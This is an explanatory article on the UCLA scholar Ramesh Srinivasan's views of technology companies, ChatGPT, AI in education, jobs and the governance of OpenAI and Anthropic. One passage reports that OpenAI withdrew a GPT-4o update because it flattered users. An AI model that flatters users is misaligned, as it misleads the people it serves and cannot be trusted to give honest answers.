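# Ramesh Srinivasan on generative AI, ChatGPT and the power of AI companies

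## Srinivasan's work and his critique of technology companies before ChatGPT

Ramesh Srinivasan (born 1976) is an American engineer and social scientist who teaches information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He studies how digital technology affects politics, work and culture. Since early 2023 he has commented often on generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video in response to a request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which the San Francisco company OpenAI released in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and is then trained further to follow instructions.

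Much of what Srinivasan has said about ChatGPT extends an argument he had already made about search engines, social networks and online shops. He argues that a handful of companies design systems for billions of people who have almost no say in what those systems do.

He came to that view with a background in engineering. UCLA lists a bachelor's degree in industrial engineering from Stanford (1998), a master's from the Media Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2002) and a Harvard doctorate in design studies (2005). He joined the UCLA faculty in 2005 and, according to his website, founded the Digital Cultures Lab, which studies new technologies with partners in dozens of countries. He was also a national surrogate, or authorised spokesman, for Bernie Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign and helped to shape its proposals on community-run and small-business alternatives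 to the big platforms, so his scholarship and politics openly overlap. He later served on an innovation policy committee for Joe Biden.

His first book, *Whose Global Village?* (2017), drew on fieldwork with Native American communities, villagers in India and others. The book is about classification. He argues that whoever decides how a database sorts knowledge also decides what counts as knowledge. He likes to illustrate this with the Dewey Decimal System, whose religious headings are largely Christian because a Christian man in a Christian society drew them up. As a remedy, he proposed working out a system's categories with the community that would use it, a method he called "fluid ontologies". His later argument about bias in AI starts from the same idea.

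### Why a few companies design for everyone else

Srinivasan often returns to the internet's origins as a public project. The US government paid for its forerunner, ARPANET, which had its first node at UCLA. In *Telling a Different Story about Technology, with Ramesh Srinivasan*, an interview for a nonprofit on whose board he sits, he told Emily Jacobi (2020) that the public bore the cost while private firms took the profit. In *Beyond the Valley* (2019), the fullest statement of his views from these years, he writes that the open network became a mass of privately owned "digital fences, highways, roads, bridges, and walls" that steer people along paths profitable to the owners. He grants that Amazon, Google and other technology companies make useful products, which he uses himself, but he objects that users accept the terms without any means of working out what they have given up.

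Srinivasan explains why so few firms hold this power partly by how engineers are trained. "We're trained to optimize systems to be as efficient and fast as possible," he told Sophie Roell in *The best books on Silicon Valley*, a January 2020 interview, adding that neither their schooling nor their jobs teach them much about economics, politics or other cultures. He also points to market power. Amazon rents computing capacity to other businesses and also runs a shop, and he said that if what it learns from the first gives it an unfair edge in the second, that is monopolistic behaviour. Amazon has also tried to control the whole chain from warehouse to doorstep. Another reason is that private companies have a duty to maximize profit or valuation, which pushes them to squeeze labour costs and capture people's attention. And because people assume technology is neutral, few ask who made the choices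 behind it.

He gives Myanmar as an example of the harm. By his account, Facebook treated the Burmese military, which was committing genocide against the Rohingya, as a legitimate source and treated the victims as terrorists. He told Roell that a company staffed mostly by white and some Asian men in California was never going to understand the country's politics, and that it could have worked with Southeast Asian human rights organisations instead.

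These explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is ignorance, consultation should help considerably, and companies might even welcome it. But a company driven by profit can understand Myanmar perfectly well and still prefer whatever keeps people on the site. Srinivasan holds both views, and his emphasis shifts with the audience. In late 2019 the socialist magazine Jacobin introduced him in its interview *Democratize the Internet* (2019) as someone who thinks the big firms "must be confronted, not courted and appeased". A few weeks later he told Roell that he did not want to find fault with engineers and executives, that the Facebook people he met on conference panels were mostly "a bit clueless", and that he hoped to persuade companies to try other ways of making money. By June 2020 he was writing that only regulation would force them to cooperate.

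### The phone networks of Oaxaca

*Beyond the Valley* also describes alternatives. Srinivasan points to a neighbourhood network in Red Hook, Brooklyn, that helped residents after Hurricane Sandy, to a community technology project in Detroit, and to Kenyans who recycle electronic waste into working devices. He has also suggested that drivers should own all or part of a company like Uber. *In Oaxaca, an Unlikely Union Between Hackers and Indigenous Peoples*, an article adapted from the book, describes at length Telecomunicaciones Indígenas Comunitarias (TIC), a federation of village mobile phone networks in the mountains of southern Mexico.

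The first of these networks was in Talea de Castro, a mostly Zapotec village of about 2,400 people. An anthropologist who lived there for more than two years describes it in SAPIENS's *Why a Mexican Village's DIY Cellphone Network Matters*. Mexico's biggest telecom company had told residents that service would be unprofitable because the village was too remote and small. In 2011, two residents met the founders of Rhizomatica, a group that helps rural communities build their own networks. The village assembly voted to contribute 400,000 pesos, then about US$30,000.

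That sum was enough because the network needs only a suitcase-sized base station, an antenna, electricity and an internet connection. Free software called OpenBTS connects the phones within range to one another, and calls to the outside world travel over the internet. Villagers put up the antenna through *tequio*, the communal labour that Oaxacan villages have long required of their citizens. The team switched the system on in March 2013 (Srinivasan gives 2012 as the year Talea joined). Within weeks it had more than 700 subscribers. Local calls were free, and a call to the United States cost less than two cents a minute.

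Srinivasan focuses on who owns the network and who makes the decisions. In the arrangement he describes, each community owns its own equipment, and subscribers pay 42 pesos a month (about US$2), most of which stays in the village to cover the internet connection, electricity and labour. The partner communities govern TIC through assemblies like those where villagers debate and vote on other shared business. A commercial carrier, by contrast, signs up customers one at a time and sets its own price. The telecom industry calls places like Talea the "last mile", and he asks what would happen if designers treated them as the first. TIC also won a legal fight that matters for anyone who wants to copy it. In July 2016, Mexico's regulator granted it the first licences for "social indigenous use" of the airwaves, covering Oaxaca and four other states (Parra Hinojosa, 2016).

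Talea is a good example, but a weaker one than Srinivasan makes it look. CASTAC's *Connectedness in a Time of Pandemic*, by the same anthropologist, reports that most villagers had left the community network for Movistar, a national carrier, by 2019, the year *Beyond the Valley* came out. Movistar promised mobile data for smartphones, which the village system could not offer, and some residents had accused the couple who led the project of corruption. Srinivasan's article presents Talea as the first member and mentions none of this. The network was also not entirely "beyond the Valley", because a Silicon Valley firm, Range Networks, built the base station, and Srinivasan himself notes that long-distance calls often pass through servers in the United States.

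The federation outlasted its first member. Srinivasan counted more than 3,500 users in at least 63 communities, and CASTAC later put the total at about 4,000 in more than 70. That averages fewer than sixty users per village, so growth has come from adding villages rather than signing up whole populations. Elsewhere, in a village in Puebla, a community network started in 2020 had to pause when Telcel, a big carrier, brought in 4G, according to El Cronista's *La comunidad indígena que desafía a las grandes telefónicas*. Its organisers kept the cooperative but gave up owning the towers, and came back as a "virtual" operator, which sells service under its own name over another company's network.

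Srinivasan told Jacobi that such projects "might not supplant the scale-based dominance of Facebook or Amazon", but that they matter because they run on a different logic and prove that people can do it. He went further with Roell, agreeing that small initiatives cannot compete at all without subsidies and rules that open the market. Nathan Schneider (2019), whom Srinivasan interviewed for the book, wanted more on this point. In *Beyond the Valley*, a review for Times Higher Education, he counted sixteen of the twenty-five chapters as largely American critique, found fewer than a hundred pages of international examples, and thought the book left the sophisticated proposals to others.

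### The digital bill of rights and oversight of the internet

The nearest Srinivasan came to a programme was his "digital bill of rights", which he set out in the Guardian in early 2020 and again that June, with Rene Bermudez as co-author, in CNN's *How Silicon Valley is putting our rights at risk* (2020). The June version, which the university summarised in UCLA's *Ramesh Srinivasan*, asked for:

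- disclosure of what data companies collect about people, who collects it and why;
- public governance and auditing of algorithms, including AI and facial recognition systems;
- payment to the people whose data the companies profit from;
- active antitrust investigations of the big technology companies;
- notice to citizens whenever they interact with an AI system;
- a part for the communities that police and courts treat most harshly in creating the technology those institutions use.

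PBS SoCal's *Beyond Silicon Valley* recounts that by the autumn he was also calling for a crackdown on data brokers, which buy and sell personal information, and for reform of Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

Payment for data is an odd item on the list, because five months earlier he had told Roell that he had "some issues" with the idea. He said that nobody can say what a person's data is worth at a given moment, and that trying to find out would itself invade privacy. In the op-ed, he and Bermudez did not answer either objection, or say which agency would carry out the audits, what an auditor would test for, or what would happen to a company that failed. As evidence of public support, they cited a 2019 Gallup poll in which 48% of American adults wanted technology companies regulated.

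The case for oversight is the strongest part of the piece. Social media companies rank posts to hold attention, and sensational posts hold it best, so the feed people rely on for news favours fear and anger. Twitter and Facebook had responded with self-regulation, writing and enforcing their own rules. Facebook used independently certified outside fact-checkers, but its own engineers and executives still made the final decisions. Srinivasan and Bermudez called such systems "black boxes", meaning that users cannot see how they work, and pointed out that police departments buy equally opaque software.

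Srinivasan was less settled on what should replace self-regulation. In *How has the internet splintered our democracy?*, a video for the website Big Think, he proposed that reputable journalists from across the political spectrum should design and audit Facebook's news algorithms together with its engineers. But journalists are not elected, and a company that invites them in can also end their access. What he demanded in the CNN piece was closer to public oversight in the stricter sense, binding scrutiny by bodies that answer to citizens. In the same Big Think video, he made the more radical suggestion that communities harmed by predictive policing or courtroom algorithms should help decide "whether those systems should exist". This goes further than an audit, which usually takes the system for granted and assesses how well it works.

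### Automation

On 29 October 2019, the day *Beyond the Valley* appeared, Srinivasan published an op-ed in the Los Angeles Times, *Automation is likely to eliminate nearly half our jobs* (2019). According to a repost on The NewsTalkers, *The U.S. Is Unprepared for Workforce Automation*, its central figure is an Oxford estimate that as many as 47% of jobs in developed nations will vanish within 25 years, in offices as well as factories. This appears to be the figure that the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published in 2013. If so, the op-ed overstates it. Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American employment was in occupations at high risk of automation, based on what machines might become able to do. They did not forecast how many jobs would disappear.

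His argument about who gains does not depend on the number. He wrote that rising productivity once lifted workers' living standards, but that the proceeds now go mostly to investors and executives. He told Roell that Instagram sold for $1 billion in 2012 with 12 employees, within three months of the bankruptcy of Kodak, which by his count had 35,000. Instagram did not put Kodak out of business, so the comparison is weak evidence of job losses, but it does show how few people now need to share in a very large sum. He saw gig work, such as driving for Uber, as a likely step towards full automation, and he wanted displaced workers to get money and retraining for secure, unionised jobs. In January 2020 he asked "at what cost?" about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but by May, with the pandemic under way, he was telling Jacobi that it was one of the things people could now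 see they needed.

### How a large language model produces text

None of this was about programs that write, so it helps to know roughly how such a program works before judging what he later said about ChatGPT. A developer gathers an enormous amount of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters, that calculates a probability for every token that could come next in a text. During training, software measures the model's error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2 after "The capital of France is", the error is about 1.6; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. The software then slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. Predicting that much text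 well takes grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, which the parameters come to encode. At this stage the model can continue a text but is unreliable at answering questions, so developers train it further on sample conversations, people's ratings of competing answers and, more recently, problems whose solutions a computer can check. To write a reply, the model computes its probabilities, and the software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. This basic process doesn't check whether sentences are true, which is one reason a model can state a falsehood fluently. Many current products add web search, and many models work through a problem at length before answering, which helps but doesn't eliminate the errors.

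The remedies Srinivasan had proposed by 2020 are harder to apply to a model of this kind. He and Bermudez objected to secrecy, which a law can end by making a company hand over its code. But an auditor with every parameter of a language model could still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer, because even its developers only partly understand how it works. Community ownership is also harder. Talea's assembly could approve the money for a phone network in an afternoon, but training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips. In practice, a community that wants its own capable model will have to start from one that a company has already trained and released.

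## From 2023: what he said ChatGPT is and does to students and workers

Srinivasan's first public remarks on ChatGPT were dismissive. In early 2023, a few months after its release, he told the online news show The Young Turks that it matches patterns without reasoning or thinking. "It's a game, it's a toy," he said, fun to use but "not anything to do with intelligence". According to UCLA's *Ramesh Srinivasan on ChatGPT* (2023), he added that it only returns "mass cultural patterns", which he called the opposite of people's ability to reason, grow and even be irrational. He also said that the linguist Noam Chomsky had called ChatGPT "high-tech plagiarism" in their emails.

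Chomsky was using the phrase in public too. My Modern Met's *Noam Chomsky Says ChatGPT Is a Form of "High-Tech Plagiarism"* quotes an interview in which he said that ChatGPT undermines education, though he also blamed schools for teaching in ways that push students towards shortcuts. The phrase is a poor description of the software, because a language model can reproduce passages that occur many times in its training text, but most of what it writes is a new sequence of words. The phrase fits a student who hands in the result as their own work much better.

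### A search engine, a feed or something else

Srinivasan gave a fuller account in April 2023, when Phoebe Brous interviewed him for *Deep Dive*, a podcast of UCLA's student newspaper, the Daily Bruin. The paper published the episode that October (Brous, 2023). Brous also interviewed Violet Peng, a UCLA computer scientist who works on programs that understand and generate language, so readers can compare the two explanations.

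Peng explained next-word prediction by having Brous finish sentences such as "For dinner I ate..." (spaghetti) and "For breakfast I had..." (oatmeal). Adding "as a vegetarian" changes the likely answers, so a model that predicts well has to pick up what the context implies. Peng said researchers had worked on this task for more than twenty years, and that the change was in computing power and the quality of the models. She contrasted these models with a search engine, which mostly matches keywords and leaves the user to choose among the results.

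Srinivasan said that ChatGPT is "not actually that different" from other big data platforms. He said it correlates a query with bodies of data, much as Google's search engine or a social media feed does. This comparison misses the distinction Peng drew. A search engine finds existing documents, which the user can open to see who wrote them, while a language model on its own computes new text that may have no document behind it. Early versions of ChatGPT could therefore cite articles that nobody had written, an error that a properly working search engine doesn't make.

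He also said that the output of almost any such platform is based on patterns in data "gathered about us". That is true of a feed, which ranks posts by what a particular person has clicked on. But ChatGPT in April 2023 had been trained on text that other people had written, and it did not keep a profile of the user between conversations. Many chatbots now search the web and remember earlier conversations, which brings them closer to his description.

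He was more careful about attention. Feeds select what will outrage people or hold their interest, and he said it was "not totally clear" whether ChatGPT's designers had a similar aim. This was a good question because people's ratings help shape a model's answers, and people tend to like being agreed with. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users, and said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

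### Pattern matching and the results of 2026

"Pattern matching" is a fair but rough description of how a model learns to predict text. Srinivasan was wrong to infer from it what the model could not do. A system may get very good at predicting the next line of a proof by learning to work out what follows from the previous lines.

The clearest test came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann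 Hypothesis* (November 2026). Mathematicians had looked for a proof for more than 160 years without finding one, so Claude had none in its training data to copy, and Lean rejects a step that merely sounds right. Alpöge guided the approach, but he said that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

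One famous theorem could be a fluke. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on work closer to routine research. The test had 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, of a kind that typically takes a world expert up to a day. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the errors were in the human solutions. The problems were well defined, and the test did not measure whether a model can choose a question worth asking. But it did measure reasoning, and a model could not have passed it by recalling text alone.

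So the claim that these systems have nothing to do with intelligence is false on any ordinary meaning of the word. Srinivasan could reply that he means something different by intelligence, which includes experience, growth and care for other people. No benchmark could refute that claim, but it wouldn't tell us what the software can or can't do, and he had used it to call the software a toy. He still held this view in February 2026, when he complained at Web Summit Qatar of technologies that "treat human intelligence as correlation", which he equated with pattern matching, as UCLA reported.

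Two of his other arguments are stronger without this claim, because a more capable model can do more of a student's thinking and poses a greater threat to jobs. His complaints about OpenAI's secrecy and pursuit of profit depend on other evidence. He told Brous that the technology was not "particularly spectacular" and that only its effects on people were the problem, and he presented creativity and care as what makes us human. He loses that reassurance if a model can do original mathematics, because people can no longer count on analysis to set them apart at work. The case for learning analysis would then have to rest more on how it benefits the learner.

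### Students who skip the work

Srinivasan objects to ChatGPT in education because it produces what a critical, analytical or imaginative student would produce, while the student does none of the thinking. He told Brous that teaching does not consist of "dumping information" onto students. In his view, students learn by trying things and making mistakes, which the tool lets them avoid. He said he didn't like to judge anyone for using it, but that a student who relies on it too much is wasting time and money at UCLA and letting a "total black box" stand in for them.

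He did accept some uses of ChatGPT, though he thought there might not be many. His example was an anthropologist with no training in programming who asks ChatGPT for several versions of a piece of software and then studies them as cultural texts, as a scholar might study a novel or an advertisement. He saw a difficulty even with this use, because OpenAI published neither its source code nor much about how its models learn. Peng, whose second language is English, used ChatGPT to polish her emails. She thought students should be able to do the same, because the content would still be theirs.

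UCLA's Academic Senate had just prohibited ChatGPT in coursework unless the instructor allowed it. Asked about this, Srinivasan said that "policing something never works". He preferred to persuade students, and to set a range of assignments for which they couldn't use ChatGPT or wouldn't want to. He also wanted them to ask what values and business models lie behind the technology, and to learn economics alongside computing. Peng likewise opposed both a total ban and unrestricted use. She wanted detailed guidelines that included the reasons behind them, so that students could work out what to do in cases the rules didn't cover. She also pointed out that teachers had no adequate way to detect the use of ChatGPT.

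Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested the central worry in an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each session, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised it, and then they sat an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with only their books and notes, with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, or with a tutoring version. Teachers helped prepare the tutor, which had the correct solutions and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only books and notes, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than the books-and-notes group, while the tutor group did about as well as the books-and-notes group.

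The experiment is good evidence for Srinivasan's view of how the harm comes about. Many pupils with the plain chatbot asked it for the answer and later did worse on the exam. But the harm nearly vanished when the designers changed what the program would do, so classroom tools may be more useful than he expected. Still, pupils who used the redesigned tutor did much better in practice but showed no clear gain on the exam. The experiment covered only a few sessions of school mathematics with a 2023 model, so it can't show what happens to a university student who writes essays with AI for four years.

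The pupils who did worse on the exam did not think they had learned less, which makes his preferred remedy look harder. It is difficult to persuade people to give up a tool for harming their learning if they don't notice the harm. Setting assignments that students can't do with AI has also become harder since 2023. Peng thought then that the code in her course was probably too advanced for ChatGPT to be much use, but few teachers could assume that now. Oral exams, supervised writing and fieldwork still work, but they take a lot of staff time and are hard to run without some of the policing he dislikes.

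### From encoded bias to "mass cultural patterns"

Srinivasan traced bias in AI to the people who build it and the data it learns from. In a short Big Think video, *Busting the myth of 'neutral' AI*, Srinivasan (2020) said that everyone has unconscious biases, which doesn't make them bad people, and that "we encode our ways of seeing the world" into what we make, including his own book. He also said, as quoted in ArnoldIT's *Smart Software* (2020), that AI systems learn from existing data sets, and so "they're learning from an unequal world". Even a team with the best intentions could build a biased system if the data it used were biased.

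The second route matters more in a language model than it did in the databases of his first book. The model learns associations from what people have written, and the most common ones influence its answers most. Nobody at OpenAI draws up a list of categories the way Dewey drew up headings for religion. In Peng's breakfast example, Brous said "oatmeal", and Peng remarked that such answers depend on cultural background. A student in Chennai might have said "idli", a steamed rice cake. A model trained on far more American than South Indian writing will tend to say "oatmeal" unless the context suggests another answer. "Mass cultural patterns" is therefore a claim about bias, because what many people have written becomes the default for everyone. The developers' own views influence the model later, when they decide which answers to reward.

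Since 2022 he has said little about bias in language models in particular. When he talked about cultural diversity with Royer (2024), in *Q&A*, he focused on social media feeds, which he said show people either what their own circle already thinks or what will inflame them. In UCLA's *Ramesh Srinivasan Explores "Utopias"*, about the launch of his podcast, he made the broader complaint that private systems "written by and for elites" increasingly mediate people's lives. In February 2025 he recorded an episode with Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*. The episode notes in *Utopias with Dr. Ramesh Srinivasan* list "Machine Bias", an investigation of software that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, a different kind of system from ChatGPT.

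There is some evidence that AI makes writing more alike. Researchers from Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford found that AI-generated websites were a third more similar to one another in meaning than other websites, according to Daily Trojan's *Artificial intelligence is killing the creative* (2026). The share of websites that were AI-generated or AI-assisted doubled from 17.6% in May 2023 to 35.3% in May 2025. The similarity finding fits what Srinivasan said, but the researchers compared different sites. If people mostly use AI for product pages and marketing copy, those sites might have resembled one another anyway. Srinivasan's claim is also about cultural bias. To show that, researchers would have to find out whose habits and opinions the text converges on, and whether a user who asks for another perspective gets a good one.

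### Jobs and who profits

Srinivasan told Brous that the main problems with ChatGPT were its effects on workers and on education. Yet he said that economic insecurity is "not the fault of technology" but arises because private corporations introduce the technology and make money from it. On The Young Turks he had pointed out that Microsoft was putting money into OpenAI while cutting thousands of jobs. At a conference in Munich that January he described Facebook, Airbnb and Uber as enormously valuable companies that own almost nothing and employ few people. He also complained that many such companies weren't even profitable, and gave Brous the example of Uber, which has made a profit every year starting in 2023.

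Srinivasan has continued to comment as AI has moved into creative work. His *Interviews & Appearances* lists a USA Today item of 20 September 2025 on whether AI-generated art could replace human creators, and a CBS interview of 17 December 2025 on Disney's $1 billion deal with OpenAI. The deal let people use Disney characters in videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, explained that it did not cover likenesses or voices. He said that the change would happen regardless and that Disney would "rather participate" (Fortune, 2025).

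The Disney deal illustrates Srinivasan's point about ownership. Under American law a company usually owns what its employees create on the job, so Disney can license a character without asking the animators who drew it. Writers who hold their own copyright are in a better position. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by book authors, whose works it had taken from pirate libraries. In both cases the money depended on who held the legal rights, and many of the people whose work trained the models hold no rights that AI companies would have to buy.

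Evidence from late 2026 on the overall job market is mixed. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that US companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the well over a million people US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. Unemployment was low in November 2026, at 4.0%, but payrolls shrank by 6,000, HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026).

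The layoff count could be too high or too low. Companies supply the reasons for layoffs themselves, and adopting AI sounds better to investors than having hired too many people. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the consultancy Oxford Economics calls this "AI washing" and told clients that companies did not appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale. But the count also leaves out freelance illustrators who stop getting commissions and graduates whom nobody hires.

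Researchers have found the clearest signs of trouble among graduates. The Stanford economist Bharat Chandar found that hiring had slowed for workers aged 22 to 25, especially in jobs where AI can do much of the work. He cautioned that it is hard to separate AI from other causes, such as remote work, according to San José Spotlight. He had not expected to find much. In a post for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), he explained that the main US household survey showed little effect overall, and that its samples become very small for a single age group in one occupation. Junior programmers could easily have a bad few years even with a national unemployment rate of 4.0%.

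In Qatar, Srinivasan had mocked the tens of thousands of jobs that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Larry Ellison of Oracle were promising: "What jobs? Where?" Part of the answer now is construction work tied to data centres, which Goldman estimates is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend, according to the same December article in Fortune. That is more than all the layoffs Goldman counts. But these jobs end when construction does, and they are little help to people in marketing, graphic design and customer service, where Goldman sees AI holding down employment.

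His argument is about who gets the money, so the most relevant figure is the share of national income that goes to employees. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and that the year is on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. He had warned of this in 2019, when he wrote that productivity gains were going to investors and executives.

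It still doesn't prove that AI is the cause. Economists had been debating the decline in labour's share for years before ChatGPT, and blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the dominance of a few large firms, among other things. The share can also fall while wages rise, if profits rise faster. It also depends on how statisticians define the figure. Gross income includes the wear and ageing of equipment, so an economy that buys huge numbers of chips and replaces them every few years will show a lower share for employees even if nobody's profits rise.

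Srinivasan's own claim is even harder to test with national figures, because he says workers would fare better with the same technology under different owners. To test this, researchers would have to compare similar businesses that adopt the same AI tools, some owned by investors and some by their workers, and see who keeps their job and who gets the savings.

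## 2023 to early 2026: company control and talk of AI catastrophe

In 2023 Srinivasan applied his criticism of who profits from technology to OpenAI. He said the company had dropped its founding purpose for money, that it publishes little about its models, and that it builds on an internet taxpayers paid for. He had also argued at DLD, a technology conference in Munich, that investors value the whole industry far above what it earns. Some of these claims are much stronger than others.

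### OpenAI's change of form

According to UCLA, Srinivasan said on The Young Turks that ChatGPT's technology was meant to benefit humanity, but that OpenAI became "a for-profit company" as soon as the hype grew and Microsoft started investing heavily. He had the order wrong. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015 and created a profit-making arm in March 2019 because it needed more money for computing than donors would give. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion that July, and ChatGPT came out more than three years after the profit-making arm was created. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their stake, with anything above that going to the nonprofit.

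In fact, OpenAI changed before it had a popular product, which suggests that it did so because training large models is expensive. Any nonprofit that wanted to build such models would have faced the same costs, however sincere its founders were.

In early 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board still had legal control, and that November it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days, with a largely new board. This is better evidence for Srinivasan's view than the history he gave, because the directors had no duty to investors but still could not enforce their decision against the staff and funders.

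In October 2025 OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The cap on returns was removed. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, with employees and other investors holding the rest. The foundation still appoints the directors and can remove them. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control but dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, both elected officials, who therefore had some say.

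### Secrecy and the public's share

Srinivasan told Brous that OpenAI is "not open in any way at all". A month before the interview, the company had released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, design or training data, citing competition and safety. But "at all" was an overstatement, since OpenAI had given away its speech recognition model, Whisper, in 2022. In August 2025 it also released two language models whose parameters anyone can download, though it did not release their training data. Its leading models remain closed.

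His point about taxpayers is true of the early internet, but it applies to every business that operates online. Private money also paid for much of what ChatGPT depends on. Researchers at Google devised the transformer, ChatGPT's underlying design, and companies built most of today's cables and data centres. So the history gives the public a moral claim to some return, but it doesn't show how large that return should be. Companies might answer that they repay the public through tax, but a company that loses as much as OpenAI does will normally owe little tax on profits.

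### Valuation and losses

In DLD's *Tech, Trust & Society*, an interview before the Munich conference, Srinivasan said that a company's valuation is "no longer clearly tied to profitability". On stage he called the business model "not particularly sustainable". His examples were poor. Facebook's parent company earned about $23 billion in 2022, and Airbnb made its first annual profit that year. Uber was indeed losing money, but it was worth roughly $60 billion, not the "hundreds of billions" he gave.

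OpenAI fits the argument far better. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its operating loss was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion the quarter before. Revenue grew faster than the loss, so the company lost about $1.09 for each dollar it took in, down from about $1.50. The third-quarter loss excludes $2.6 billion in share-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Including it brings the loss to $13.5 billion. A year earlier, investors had valued the company at $500 billion.

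That isn't necessarily foolish. Investors pay for the profits they expect later, and Uber's shareholders did eventually get some. But a company with losses this large depends on whoever can keep funding it, and is under pressure to find new income. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, although Altman had once called them a "last resort". By August the advertisements were on course to bring in $1 billion a year, only about 2% of the company's annualised revenue. In 2023 Srinivasan had been unsure whether ChatGPT's designers were trying to hold people's attention, and advertising gives them a reason to do so.

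### Who controls Anthropic

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, filed to sell shares to the public. The filing illustrates who runs an AI company, and Fortune described its terms in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026). A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold that share through a company of their own.

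If every other shareholder voted to make Anthropic publish what data it trains on and the founders objected, the proposal would get at most 49.9% of the vote and fail. Selling stock would not weaken the founders' control, and they can all give away the 80% of their equity that each has pledged without losing the special share's vote. Their control ends only when fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but an amendment can change it.

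Anthropic's control structure complicates Srinivasan's long-standing argument that the duty to maximise profit or valuation pushes companies to do harm. Its outside investors would find it unusually hard to force the founders to put profit first, though the company still has to pay for chips and keep up with its rivals. His complaint that a few people decide for everyone else applies in full, because the rules that limit investors' power also limit the public's, and citizens elect neither the founders nor the trustees.

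Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed what such private control can mean in practice. Gioino (2026) wrote in *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei's principled stand* that the dispute began after the company reportedly raised concerns about the military's use of its Claude model in the January 2026 raid on Nicolás Maduro. A $200 million contract was at stake. Nolan (2026) reported in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'* that Anthropic refused to support mass surveillance inside the United States or fully autonomous weapons, and rejected what the Pentagon called its "best and final" offer. President Trump then ordered the federal government to stop working with the company, Ma (2026) reported in Fortune. The administration also designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post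 (2026) that Congress should set rules for such uses.

Srinivasan discussed the dispute on Al Jazeera on 28 February 2026. A year earlier, according to UCLA, he had told the BBC that the United States had never seen "so close a marriage" between the state and a few billionaires. The dispute doesn't fit that description well, since the president was punishing a technology company for refusing him. But it supports Srinivasan's older point about the lack of public rules, because whether the military could use a leading model to watch Americans depended largely on the terms of one contract. People who approve of Anthropic's limits have no way to keep them in place if its leaders change their minds.

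### DeepSeek and the global divide

In early 2025 Srinivasan thought DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had shown a cheaper and more open way to build AI. It had released a language model that came close to ChatGPT. He told Democracy Now! that the model had cost $6 million, compared with the hundreds of billions allocated to projects like Stargate, a plan for American data centres. He credited the open-source community, whose members build on one another's published work.

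The comparison is misleading because DeepSeek's figure covered only the estimated computing cost of one model's final training run, leaving out salaries, earlier experiments and chip purchases. Stargate's budget was for buildings and equipment to train and run many models over years. He was right that good models could cost less than investors had assumed. But he also expected Silicon Valley to learn that it didn't need "astronomical funds", and it went on to spend more. A company that finds a cheaper method can use it to train a more powerful model for the same money.

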